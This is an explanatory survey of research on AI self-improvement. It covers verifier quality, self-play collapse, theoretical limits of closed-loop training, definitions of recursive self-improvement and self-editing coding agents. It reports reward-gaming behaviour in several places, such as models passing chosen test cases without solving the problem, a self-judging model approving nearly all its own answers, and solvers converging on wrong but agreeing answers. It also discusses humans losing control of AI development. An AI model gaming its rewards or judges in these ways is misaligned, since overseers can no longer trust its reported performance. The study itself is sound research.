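Proof checkers give the most reliable feedback on self-generated data, but they don't measure whether a theorem is worth proving or whether a formal statement captures what a person meant. Program tests are the next most reliable, although a model can learn to pass the chosen cases without solving the general problem. Learned judges can assess essays and summaries, which tests can't, but training may lead the model to produce bad answers that the judges rate highly. The weakest signal is the model's own confidence, or the agreement among its attempts, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will be both confident and consistent.

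Evidence on self-correction supports ranking the model's own judgment last among sources of feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse by trying. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less to correct the meaning. Models do somewhat better when they check an explicit requirement, such as a word limit. Chen, Wang and Qu report that almost every new system they collected in this area now gets its criticism from an outside source, such as running code or looking up a document.

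*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which a model that judges its own work during training comes to approve nearly everything it writes. The same weights produce the answers and the verdicts, so the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the verdicts become more lenient, and the training rule does not favor better answers over leniency. The judge also starts with the same misconceptions as the writer, so it is likely to miss the writer's errors. A separate judge with fixed weights prevents the growing leniency but can still have misconceptions of its own.

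### How self-play collapses

R-Zero, which treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, shows how a weak check can get worse over several rounds. Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to say. If the Solver attempts a question nine times, and the question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, the majority is right 90% of the time when each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time when each attempt has a 40% chance. When the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. The Challenger is rewarded most for questions that divide the Solver's answers, so it moves towards questions on which voting is least reliable. The accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from round to round. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which reasoning models trained for a long time on their own agreement learned to ignore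 the question and give a stock answer.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two uses of a check in self-play, keeping bad problems out of the training set and scoring answers to the problems in it. They used one Qwen3 model with four billion weights in a loop much like Absolute Zero's, but the only task was predicting a Python program's output. Like Absolute Zero's, the filter let in only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any readable program got in. The solver earned its reward either by matching Python's output or by agreeing with its other attempts at the same problem.

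The solver's accuracy started at 14%. With the filter on, it rose to 71% when Python supplied the rewards for both roles and to 67% when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. Without the filter, it fell below 1% under every combination of rewards.

The agreement reward failed because it is highest when all the attempts match, right or wrong, and ambiguous programs made it easy for the attempts to agree on a wrong answer. Within about 200 training steps, the solver was earning almost the full reward for answers that were almost all wrong. The Python reward failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output could vary between runs, which left the solver with no consistent answer to learn.

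Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every accepted program has exactly one output. The solver began at about 53%. Without the filter, the agreement reward lowered its score to 38% or 18%, depending on the proposer's reward. A reward for the true output left the score roughly unchanged. This narrows their main claim that filtering the problems matters more than designing the reward, because a truthful reward can prevent collapse if the problems are already unambiguous. The filter is also a verifier, since it runs every program, so even the solver trained on agreement had outside help.

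Small increases in the filter's error rate did damage that was hard to see. When the filter accepted 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter accepted 20% of these programs, but only 0.4% when it accepted 40%. Even then, a broader average that included easier tasks remained slightly above its starting level, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the collapse.

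Progress also stalled when the filter worked perfectly. With Python supplying the rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as it reused stored problems, and then hardly at all. Late in training with a strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training set. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of new problems at the right difficulty. Letting in some faulty programs did not help, and they suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. They tested only one small model, so the percentages may not hold for others, but the plateau shows that a self-play loop can run out of useful problems even while its checks remain reliable.

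Even a stable supply of problems and a real test do not guarantee steady learning. Lin trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competitive-programming problems, rewarding only programs that passed the tests. Accuracy climbed from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although neither the problems nor the tests had changed. This result comes from a single run, but accuracy also rose and fell repeatedly when Lin ran chains of ten shorter training periods with several random starts and two model sizes.

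Lin argues that training at first strengthens useful habits the model already has, but later narrows the model to a few patterns that happen to earn rewards and overwrites its more general knowledge of how to write code. Extra penalties for changing the model too much did not prevent this.

Two other changes helped. In the seven-billion-weight model, stopping each training period soon after its expected peak and continuing from the best version raised average final accuracy from 11.8% to 22.2%. A different training rule, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, reached 20.7% without early stopping. These averages come from only three and five runs, and under the new rule accuracy still dropped about 17 points from peak to end in a typical period. But the tests stayed the same throughout, so the improvement suggests that much of the trouble was in how the model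 learned from them. A long run can also avoid collapse, as AlphaGo Zero's did.

### Two theories of closed-loop learning

Schaul's *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) considers how far a system could improve with no new information from outside. In his thought experiment, an observer judges an agent learning inside a closed system but cannot send anything into that system. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute for the observer's judgment, such as a score the system calculates.

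Schaul sets three conditions for learning from self-generated data. The feedback must be informative and keep matching what the observer wants. The agent's experience must cover a wide enough range, because a score that favours good behaviour is no use if the agent never tries that behaviour. The system must have enough memory and computing power. He calls such learning recursive when the agent's outputs become its later inputs, although a fixed training procedure can meet that definition.

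The abstract presents these conditions as enough to master any desired capability, whereas the body of the paper calls them necessary. The claim that they are necessary is easier to defend. The claim that they are enough relies heavily on the past success of large-scale reinforcement learning and on treating the feedback and coverage as adequate by definition.

Schaul's main example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs, has a proof checker test them, and stores useful intermediate results. Over time, it might build on these results to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The proof checker provides excellent feedback, but the difficulty is coverage, because nothing guarantees that the agent will ever generate the intermediate results it needs.

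Schaul accepts that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, but says no current way of training language models solves it in general. Next-word prediction cannot take a model beyond its data, human ratings come from outside the closed system, and a model trained to imitate those ratings can be exploited. He proposes many narrow language games, each with its own scoring rule, instead of a single rule for everything. This makes each rule easier to design, but the system still needs a reliable way to decide which games are worth playing.

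Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that self-training without a continuing supply of real data must degrade. In his model, P is the distribution of real data, Qₜ is the distribution of what model number t produces, and the next model learns to imitate the mixture

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where αₜ is the share of fresh real data. If that share stays constant above zero, and each model could copy the mixture perfectly, the models would gradually converge on P. Zenil's concern is with what happens when the share falls to zero, which he considers a requirement for fully autonomous self-improvement.

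In that case, rare outputs disappear. An expression the model uses once in 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 1,000. A new model trained only on those samples may never use the expression, and later models then cannot learn it from that model's output. This loss of variety is usually called model collapse. Zenil cites earlier experiments in which language models and image generators lost the rarest parts of their training data first.

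Small errors also build up. If μₜ is the average of some feature of the model's output, μ_P is its real average and ξₜ is the random error from one round of training, then

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + ξₜ

Real data pull the average back towards the truth. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², then with a constant share α of real data, the variance of the drift settles at σ² / (α(2 − α)). That is about 5σ² with 10% real data and 50σ² with 1%. With no real data, the variance grows by σ² every round until it reaches the limits of what the model can produce. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats model collapse as a separate hazard from poor self-judgment, because it would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

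The crucial assumption is that each model is trained to imitate an unselected sample of its predecessor's output. A developer can avoid the worst case by keeping a fixed share of human data in the training data. Selecting outputs is a more fundamental change, because the next model is then trained to imitate only those that passed a check.

Zenil accepts that AlphaZero escapes the argument, since the rules of a game provide a true signal. He replies that open-ended language and reasoning have no perfect verifier, so the impossibility result still holds there. That conclusion goes further than his theorems, though his warning has some force as a matter of degree. An imperfect verifier still improves the data as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Rad and colleagues that, on a fixed set of problems, learning reverses only when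 a verifier falls below that standard. They also cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which a verifier with up to 15% errors gave most of the benefit of an error-free one. Pu and colleagues found that errors do more harm in self-play, because a bad problem that gets in also influences which problems come next.

He also appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem implying that processing data cannot add information about their source. A closed loop therefore cannot discover the side effects of a new drug if its starting data contain no evidence of them. It can, however, work out consequences of what it already has. AlphaGo Zero, for example, reached superhuman play through computation from the rules of Go, which take up about a page. Zenil allows for this by distinguishing between predicting a program's output and running the program. He recommends combining language models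 with program search and models of cause and effect. Schaul and Zenil agree that a closed loop needs trustworthy feedback, and differ mainly over how much of language and reasoning can supply it.

### Limits that better checks and bigger budgets would remove

With a perfect check and unlimited computing power, most of the selection problem would vanish, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, after an astronomical number of attempts. The ceiling they measured therefore depends on computing power, though for long problems no realistic amount would be enough without a better way to search. A perfect check would also remove the false majorities and lenient verdicts. It would not by itself fix the instability that Lin found, which calls for a better training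 algorithm.

A closed loop still could not learn facts about the world that are missing from both its starting data and its checks, and nothing would push it to improve at skills that its problems never exercise. In Lin's experiments, gains on the training problems did not carry over to a separate set of harder problems under any of the training methods. A self-training system can widen its range of problems only as far as its designers allow. In Absolute Zero, for example, they allowed three kinds of problem.

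When computing power is limited, the fixed procedure also determines how much a system improves per hour of training. With more self-play, the older type of network might have achieved some of the improvement that AlphaGo Zero got from the newer type, but self-play could not have produced the new design.

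## What makes self-improvement recursive

People designed the network architecture that made AlphaGo Zero so much stronger. The idea that machines could take over this design work is almost as old as the electronic computer. Writers have since used "recursive self-improvement" to describe a program that rewrites itself, a company whose models help its engineers, and sometimes ordinary self-play.

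### Machines that design better machines

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and can evolve into more complex forms. Von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical level of complexity could only build things simpler than themselves, but that a machine above that level could build something more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive".

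Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They argue that a system can sustain recursive self-improvement only if it can form and use an adequate description of its own workings, and they find no evidence that current language models can do this fully. The threshold is a hypothesis, since nobody has a measure of a model's complexity that would locate it.

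Most later discussions of recursive self-improvement start from an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. In the passage that Salvaggio quotes, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

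By Good's definition, the machine is better than people at designing machines, but an intelligence explosion also requires that improvements not become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good's argument doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it as a technological feedback process that could involve many AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

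Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". Zhang and colleagues trace the definition to his 2001 and 2007 work on "seed AI", in which the improvement has to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms, or methods of thinking. People have accumulated knowledge and invented tools such as writing, but they still think with brains they did not design. An AI that could redesign its methods of thinking would not have that restriction.

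### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea mathematically in 2003. His Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

People first give the program a task, an initial method for solving it and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the program is doing. They also give it axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its surroundings, the costs of its actions and its own code. One part of the program then works on the task while another part searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The program switches to new code when it can prove that

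E[u | switch now] > E[u | continue]

where u is the utility and E stands for its expected value. The right-hand side includes everything the current program might still do, such as finding an even better rewrite later. A proof therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile.

Suppose the program has ten minutes to find a short route through a set of cities, and a rewrite of its code would double its search speed but take one minute to install. Installing it would leave nine minutes at double speed, equal to 18 minutes of the old search, so the rewrite is worthwhile if more searching leads to a shorter route. With only 90 seconds left, installing it would leave 30 seconds at double speed, equal to one minute of the old search, so the program should keep its current code.

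The program can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, and a better proof search may find further rewrites sooner. Zhang and colleagues explain that the program doesn't need a second program to improve the improver, a third to improve the second, and so on. The same inequality covers every level because it includes each rewrite's effects on all later rewrites.

The machine's guarantee has limits. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Some useful rewrites may therefore be unprovable, and the machine cannot make them. The proofs also depend on the axioms, so if these describe the machine's surroundings wrongly, a harmful rewrite could have a valid proof. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. According to Zhang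 and colleagues, practical self-modifying agents, including some with "Gödel Machine" in their names, rely on tests instead of proofs.

### Two meanings of weak and strong

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three levels of self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the lowest is self-modification, as when a computer virus changes its code to avoid detection without getting better at anything. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithm, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the system's ability to improve itself, which may start a feedback loop with no fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current language models and agents at the weak level and say that no deployed system has convincingly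 reached the strong one.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, uses similar terms for a different distinction. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input for making better versions of itself. Blacksmiths used iron tools to make more and better iron, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor autonomously. Ball thinks this has never happened with any technology.

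The two pairs of terms can classify the same case in opposite ways. Suppose each new AI model makes a company's engineers much better at building the next one, but people still direct all the work. Ball would call this weak recursion because the AI is only an input. It could count as strong under Yampolskiy's definition if the system in question is the whole company, since the company gets better at improving its models. Now suppose an AI builds its successor with no human help, but every generation uses the same method and doesn't get better at using it. Ball would call this strong recursion, and Yampolskiy would call it weak.

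Ball worries more about humans losing control of AI development than about the use of AI in it, which he regards as normal and often useful. Yampolskiy's distinction concerns how far improvement can go. These are separate questions, since people could remain in control of a process even if it accelerates dramatically, or lose control even if it does not accelerate at all.

### Four questions behind the definitions

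A recent definition by Chen, Wang and Qu reserves the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed external standard. This draws attention to a real danger, since a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" may improve only by that definition. But it excludes some of the clearest examples of recursion, such as a Gödel machine, which can rewrite its entire improvement procedure while keeping the utility function that people gave it as the standard. A model can also change its criteria without improving anything, for example by becoming more lenient towards its own answers.

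Wu, Wen and colleagues instead ask whether gains make a system better at producing further gains. Their survey concludes that, in limited settings, systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not show reliably accelerating improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar test of whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

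Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*. It covers any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the updated system for later tasks and further modifications. The system doesn't have to get better at making modifications, although that is part of the appeal. An agent that keeps adding equally useful notes to its memory could qualify even if it never gets better at writing them.

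The broadest of these definitions is in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND. The paper uses the term when AI systems begin to contribute to their own improvement, and offers a taxonomy of relevant activity instead of a single threshold. It finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, although no system disclosed so far chooses its own research agenda or designs its successor. By this definition, recursive self-improvement can begin long before anyone has evidence that it accelerates progress.

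In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a scheme for developing "the last AI built by humans". According to Live Science, it has five levels, with people leading most of the work at the lower levels and AI taking over more of it at the higher ones. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which studies robots that store reusable skills, uses five levels from Duan and colleagues that range from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. Its robots reach the first three levels, and the paper does not claim that they reach the fifth. A scale like this describes partial progress better than a yes-or-no definition, but it can combine autonomy and the ability to get better at improving into one measure, even though either can increase without the other.

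Four questions separate the features that these definitions combine:

1. What changes: an answer, the model's weights, the agent's scaffold or the improvement procedure?
2. Who designs the change: a person, a fixed algorithm, the AI system that is improving or another AI system?
3. Does the gain carry over, so that the next round of improvement becomes more productive?
4. How far do people direct the process by choosing its goals, checking its results and deciding what to use?

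An AI system can design a change without directing the process. A coding agent may write every line of a new training program after a person has chosen the target, and the person may still reject the result. Der Spiegel (2026) reports one expert's view that present systems fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement because people still decide which part of the code to improve and have to check the results. Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent writes for itself from changes that a separate "teacher" writes. A strong model could improve a weaker one without human help, yet neither would become better at making improvements.

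A gain can persist without carrying over. A robot that learns to open a door may remember how, but the gain carries over only if it also makes the next skill easier to learn. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" as a successor's ability to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. Self-improvement is recursive only if such gains continue along a chain of systems that each help to make the next.

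Self-improvement can be recursive even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose a system spends 100 hours of computing on a ten-point improvement. The next ten points are harder and would take the original system 150 hours, but they take the improved system 120. The first improvement made the system better at improving itself, even though the second took more work.

### Comparing the old improver with the new one

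The improver comparison tests whether a gain carries over. The experimenter gives the old and the new improver the same starting system and budget, then compares the gains they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test. In symbols, the difference is

C = g(s, I₁, B) − g(s, I₀, B)

where I₀ is the old improver, I₁ is the new one, s is the starting system and B is the budget. The function g gives the average gain that an improver produces under those conditions. If C is above zero, the new improver is better, at least from that starting point.

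Improvers need to be compared on the same starting system because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose systems A and B both score zero on a test. A has many deep faults, while B has one serious fault that is easy to repair, so any improver would add 10 points to A and 80 to B. If a run uses its old improver on A and its new improver on B, the gain rises from 10 points to 80 even though the two improvers are equally good. A much better improver may also add little to a system that is already near its highest possible score.

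Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove a general version of this point. If each state of a system always occurs with one particular improver, no number of ordinary runs can separate the improver's effect from the effect of the system it works on. To separate them, the experimenter must either make further assumptions or try an improver on a system with which it did not originally occur.

The tests that measure the gains must also play no part in choosing the changes. Suppose a loop scores a starting system and 99 proposed changes that have no real effect, and accepts each new highest score. If the scores contain independent random errors, the loop will accept about four changes on average. If those errors are normally distributed, the final score will exceed the initial one by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations of the error, even though the expected gain on fresh tests is zero.

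Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for the comparison in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four start the old and new improvers from identical systems with equal budgets. Another three use identical starting systems but do not state that the budgets are equal. Seven compare a run in which the improver changes with one in which it stays fixed. This can show that letting the improver change is useful, but the two runs usually produce different systems along the way, so they do not compare the improvers under the same conditions.

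The new improver did better in three of the four full comparisons. The fourth, for a self-modifying program called STOP, gave mixed results. In one of the successful tests, for a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy of a starting system, while the updated improver added 7.2 points to another copy. This is direct evidence of a better improver in that setting, but not of continuing acceleration. Showing acceleration would require repeated comparisons with growing differences, and an account of the resources used to make each new improver.

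A high score on ordinary tasks does not show that an agent is good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports a mismatch between coding agents' performance on programming tests and their potential for self-improvement. The best programmer in a population of agents may therefore not be the best one to modify further.

Even when a comparison shows that the new improver is better, it may not show why. The new improver may use a better method, or the same method with more knowledge from earlier attempts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes two tests for robots that learn from their failures. In the first, the same improver repairs new failures with and without the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs. In the second, an improver revises itself with and without that knowledge, and the revised version must outperform the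 original. Few claims of recursive self-improvement have evidence as specific as these tests would provide.

### The case for calling self-play recursive

Some people argue that self-play already counts as recursive self-improvement. A self-playing program learns from games it produces, and the improved program then produces the games for the next round. On this view, the process is recursive because it uses its own output, and it is self-improvement because no outside teacher supplies the games. Self-play can also bring a program to superhuman ability without human examples, which people once expected from little other than recursive self-improvement.

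The mathematics gives this argument some support. Zhou and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ; D)

where Aₜ is the current system, U is the update procedure and D contains the design settings. AlphaGo Zero fits this form because each network comes from the previous one by a fixed rule. Mathematicians call such a sequence recursive, and Schaul's use of the word covers it too.

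The usual argument against calling self-play recursive self-improvement is that it only generates data, which a procedure designed by people then uses to adjust the weights. On this view, the loop would become recursive self-improvement if the program studied its games, noticed that a certain way of reasoning had worked and deliberately used it more often. It would also count if the program analysed its losses, designed a correction to its own code and tested it. This distinction depends on who designs the change, but training can also teach a program useful habits of reasoning that nobody designed, including better ways to learn within a task. The boundary is less clear for a language model that reasons about its own work than for a Go program.

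Comparing improvers gives a better argument for the wider view. If one of two identical beginner networks trained for a day on moves that AlphaGo Zero chose early in its run, and the other trained for a day on moves it chose much later, the second would presumably become stronger because it had better moves to learn from. If AlphaGo Zero's network and search together count as the improver, then its gains in play have made it a better improver.

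Self-play in Go counts as recursive self-improvement if the network is considered part of the improver. But the training algorithm, search rules and network layout stay the same as the network gets stronger. A stronger Go network produces better training examples, but it cannot design a better training procedure or use its skill to improve a language model. Self-play is therefore recursive in the mathematical sense, but recursive self-improvement in the narrower sense requires a change to the improvement procedure, which cannot be established by comparing the performance of weaker and stronger networks.

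Others divide self-play by the roles in it. In Go, the two players have opposite aims but follow the same rules, which decide the winner. A system with an author and a critic seems closer to recursion because the critic can get better at judging the author's work. A self-rewarding language model fits this description well, although its critic shares the author's weights.

The wider definition also makes recursive self-improvement less remarkable. If all self-play counts, Bentley's point that self-improving programs are decades old applies to recursive self-improvement too. It would have existed for a long time without causing an intelligence explosion, so its existence alone would be little evidence that one is likely. Someone who expects an explosion needs evidence about the narrower process that Good described, in which machines become better at designing machines.

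Whether self-improvement is recursive also depends on what the "self" includes. Salvaggio argues that where we draw the boundary around a system affects what we can conclude about its abilities. The search algorithm is outside help if the self is AlphaGo Zero's network, but if the self is DeepMind, it includes the researchers too, and the history of AlphaGo looks like a company improving its own methods.

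*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats all of AI research and development as the system being improved. This helps trace a gain from one generation of models to the next, since a better model may take months to affect research, and only part of its advantage may carry through the rest of the development process. For example, an assistant that writes code twice as fast does not double the pace of research if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. But the system also includes people, so an improvement within it is not necessarily the AI's own work.

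### Applying the questions to five cases

| Case | What changes? | Who designs the change? | Does the gain carry over? | How far do people direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The network's weights | A fixed training algorithm | Yes, as better practice data for the same algorithm | People set the rules and procedure, then let training run |
| Self-rewarding language model | Weights used for both writing and grading | A fixed training rule that uses the model's grades | Possibly, if its grading improves | People write the grading instruction and choose the training rule |
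| Architecture search | The layout of a network | A search program | Usually not, because the new network does not run the next search | People define the possible layouts and how to score them |
| Researcher with a coding assistant | Potentially any part of the improvement procedure | The researcher and the assistant | Yes, if the work leads to a better assistant | People choose the questions and judge the results |
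| Model self-trained on AI research tasks | Its weights during training, and the improvement procedure if it later works on that | A fixed rule during training, then possibly the model | Yes, if its work produces a successor that is better at research | People set the tasks and may supervise the later research |

In architecture search, a program proposes a layout for a neural network, trains a network with that layout, and uses its measured performance to guide the next proposal. This automates part of what AlphaGo's researchers did, so unlike self-play, it changes an improvement procedure. But the resulting network might classify photographs, an ability that doesn't help design networks. Li (2026) points out that architecture search and related methods work inside spaces that people specify. A search that considers only the number and size of layers cannot find a better network of a completely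 different kind.

Architecture search could still become part of a recursive loop if it designed a better language model and that model then wrote a better search program. One successful search is not enough to establish such a loop, just as AlphaEvolve's faster training code did not show that the next Gemini model would be better at finding further improvements.

The coding assistant shows how AI's role can grow without a clear point at which recursion starts. Anthropic says its staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their files, then moved to agents that could write and edit whole files. Over this period, AI took over more of the design of individual changes. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see this kind of work as an early stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see the tools as a more mundane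 form of help for people doing their work.

Both views can be right about the same laboratory. The assistant contributes to AI development, so the work fits Ball's weak recursion. Whether it is close to Good's loop depends on how much that contribution improves the next assistant's research ability. The share of code that AI writes does not measure this, because the code may be routine or the new model may improve mainly at tasks unrelated to AI development.

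### How self-training can produce a better researcher

Self-training and recursion can overlap when the skill a model practises is AI research. "Self-Adapting Language Models" describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes training material or instructions for its own next update. A training program uses them to adjust the model's weights, then measures how well the updated model performs. That performance determines the reward for writing the update, so the model learns to write updates that produce larger gains. SEAL trains a small part of the ability that recursion needs, although the rule that supplies the reward stays fixed.

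The same approach could cover a wider range of research. Suppose a company gives a model thousands of small problems, such as making a network reach the same accuracy with less computing. A program scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use methods that succeed. This is still self-training, much like practice on Python puzzles. The company then has the old model and the newly trained one each run 100 experiments on the same training code. If the old model cuts the cost of training by 3% and the new one by 5%, self-training has produced a model that is better at improving training.

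One of the four full comparisons that Chen, Zhu and Zheng identified has this form. Lee and colleagues had a model and its next generation optimise a workflow on the same tasks, and the later generation did better. Such a result shows that training a model can make it better at making improvements, although optimising workflows is only one part of AI research.

The imagined company would next use the second model's discovery to train a third model. If the third model can cut costs by 7%, again starting from the original code and running 100 experiments, it is better at finding improvements than the second. More data or computing power could also explain the difference, so to credit the discovery, the company would have to train a version without it on the same budget. If the third model also cuts costs by only 5%, the discovery has made training cheaper without making the new model better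 at finding improvements.

A small saving in training costs is unlikely to make much difference to the next model's research ability. The model could have a more direct effect by improving its own research training, for example by writing better practice problems or a more accurate way to score them. But self-training works best on the parts of research that a program can score. Chen, Wang and Qu divide the choice of research direction into two problems, first deciding which ideas are worth checking and then checking whether they worked. Practice on problems that people have already chosen may make a model much better at checking ideas without teaching it to decide which ones are worth checking.

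## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that writes code well can edit its own scaffold, and the edited agent can then make the next edit. The underlying model usually stays frozen, so any improvement has to come from using it better.

In 2023, Eric Zelikman, the first author of STaR, and colleagues presented an early system of this kind called STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for better versions of any program it receives and keeps the one with the best score. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and uses the result as the next improver. The loop is recursive, but rewriting the improver did not reliably make it better at improving programs.

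### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps many versions of itself instead of only the latest. The search repeats five steps:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains one simple coding agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
3. A fixed routine, written by people, reads the parent's code and test results and writes an instruction about what to improve. The parent follows this instruction to edit a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
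4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough.
5. A child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The search discards the rest.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up led by the same researcher, give the formula for a very similar way of choosing parents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

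w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose an archive holds only an agent that scores 0.40 and its two children, which score 0.35 and 0.15 and have no children yet. Their chances are about 23%, 59% and 17%. The best agent is now less than half as likely a choice as the second best, because the search has already explored two changes to it. Weaker agents stay in play because a change that lowers the score at first may make a better one possible later.

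Fifty tasks from Polyglot, a programming benchmark, guided the search. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on those tasks had risen from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. About a third of the gain did not carry over, but the score on the full benchmark still more than doubled.

This process is arguably recursive because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that becomes better at programming should also become better at editing agents. But the developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that test scores are an imperfect guide to an agent's potential for self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that their system instead guides its search with a measure of a whole clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.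 An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a preferred parent if its descendants do well.

Outside programming, practising a task may not make an agent any better at editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that practises writing poetry.

### Holding the editor fixed

Scores can rise even if the editor isn't improving, because an editor that never changes can still find improvements if it gets enough attempts and a good archive to build on. One way to check whether the editor is improving is to repeat the search with the first agent making every edit, even if later agents are better at the tasks.

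Zhang and colleagues included this comparison in their tests of hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that can rewrite both parts. It has no fixed routine for choosing what to improve. The instruction in the first version was simply to modify any part of the code.

The agents worked on two tasks outside programming. They predicted whether conferences had accepted AI papers, and they wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. They practised on walking during the search, but the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median final test scores from five runs of 100 rounds.

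| Version of the search | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, before any search | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first editor throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than the version with a fixed editor on both tasks, which suggests that changes to the editor helped. They helped about as much as the researchers' own adaptations of the DGM, since the full system's small lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. But the two searches soon had different agents to edit, so this was not a full comparison of how well each editor improves agents.

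The initial agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, rather than because the underlying model could not predict which papers would succeed. In the median run, the first editor did not fix this problem in 100 rounds. That editor was very weak, which left a lot of room for improvement.

### A measured improvement in the improver

Another experiment in *Hyperagents* comes much closer to a full improver comparison. Zhang and colleagues took editors that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and tested them on a new problem, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics questions. An evolved editor and the original editor each started with the same simple task program and had 50 rounds to improve it. Neither could change itself during the test.

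The evolved editor raised the share of correct grades by 62 percentage points, while the original editor's median gain was zero. Moving only the evolved task program to the new problem and keeping the original editor produced a gain of just 10 points, so most of the benefit came from the evolved editor. Agents from the adapted DGM gained nothing on the same problem, which suggests that what they had learned was specific to their earlier tasks.

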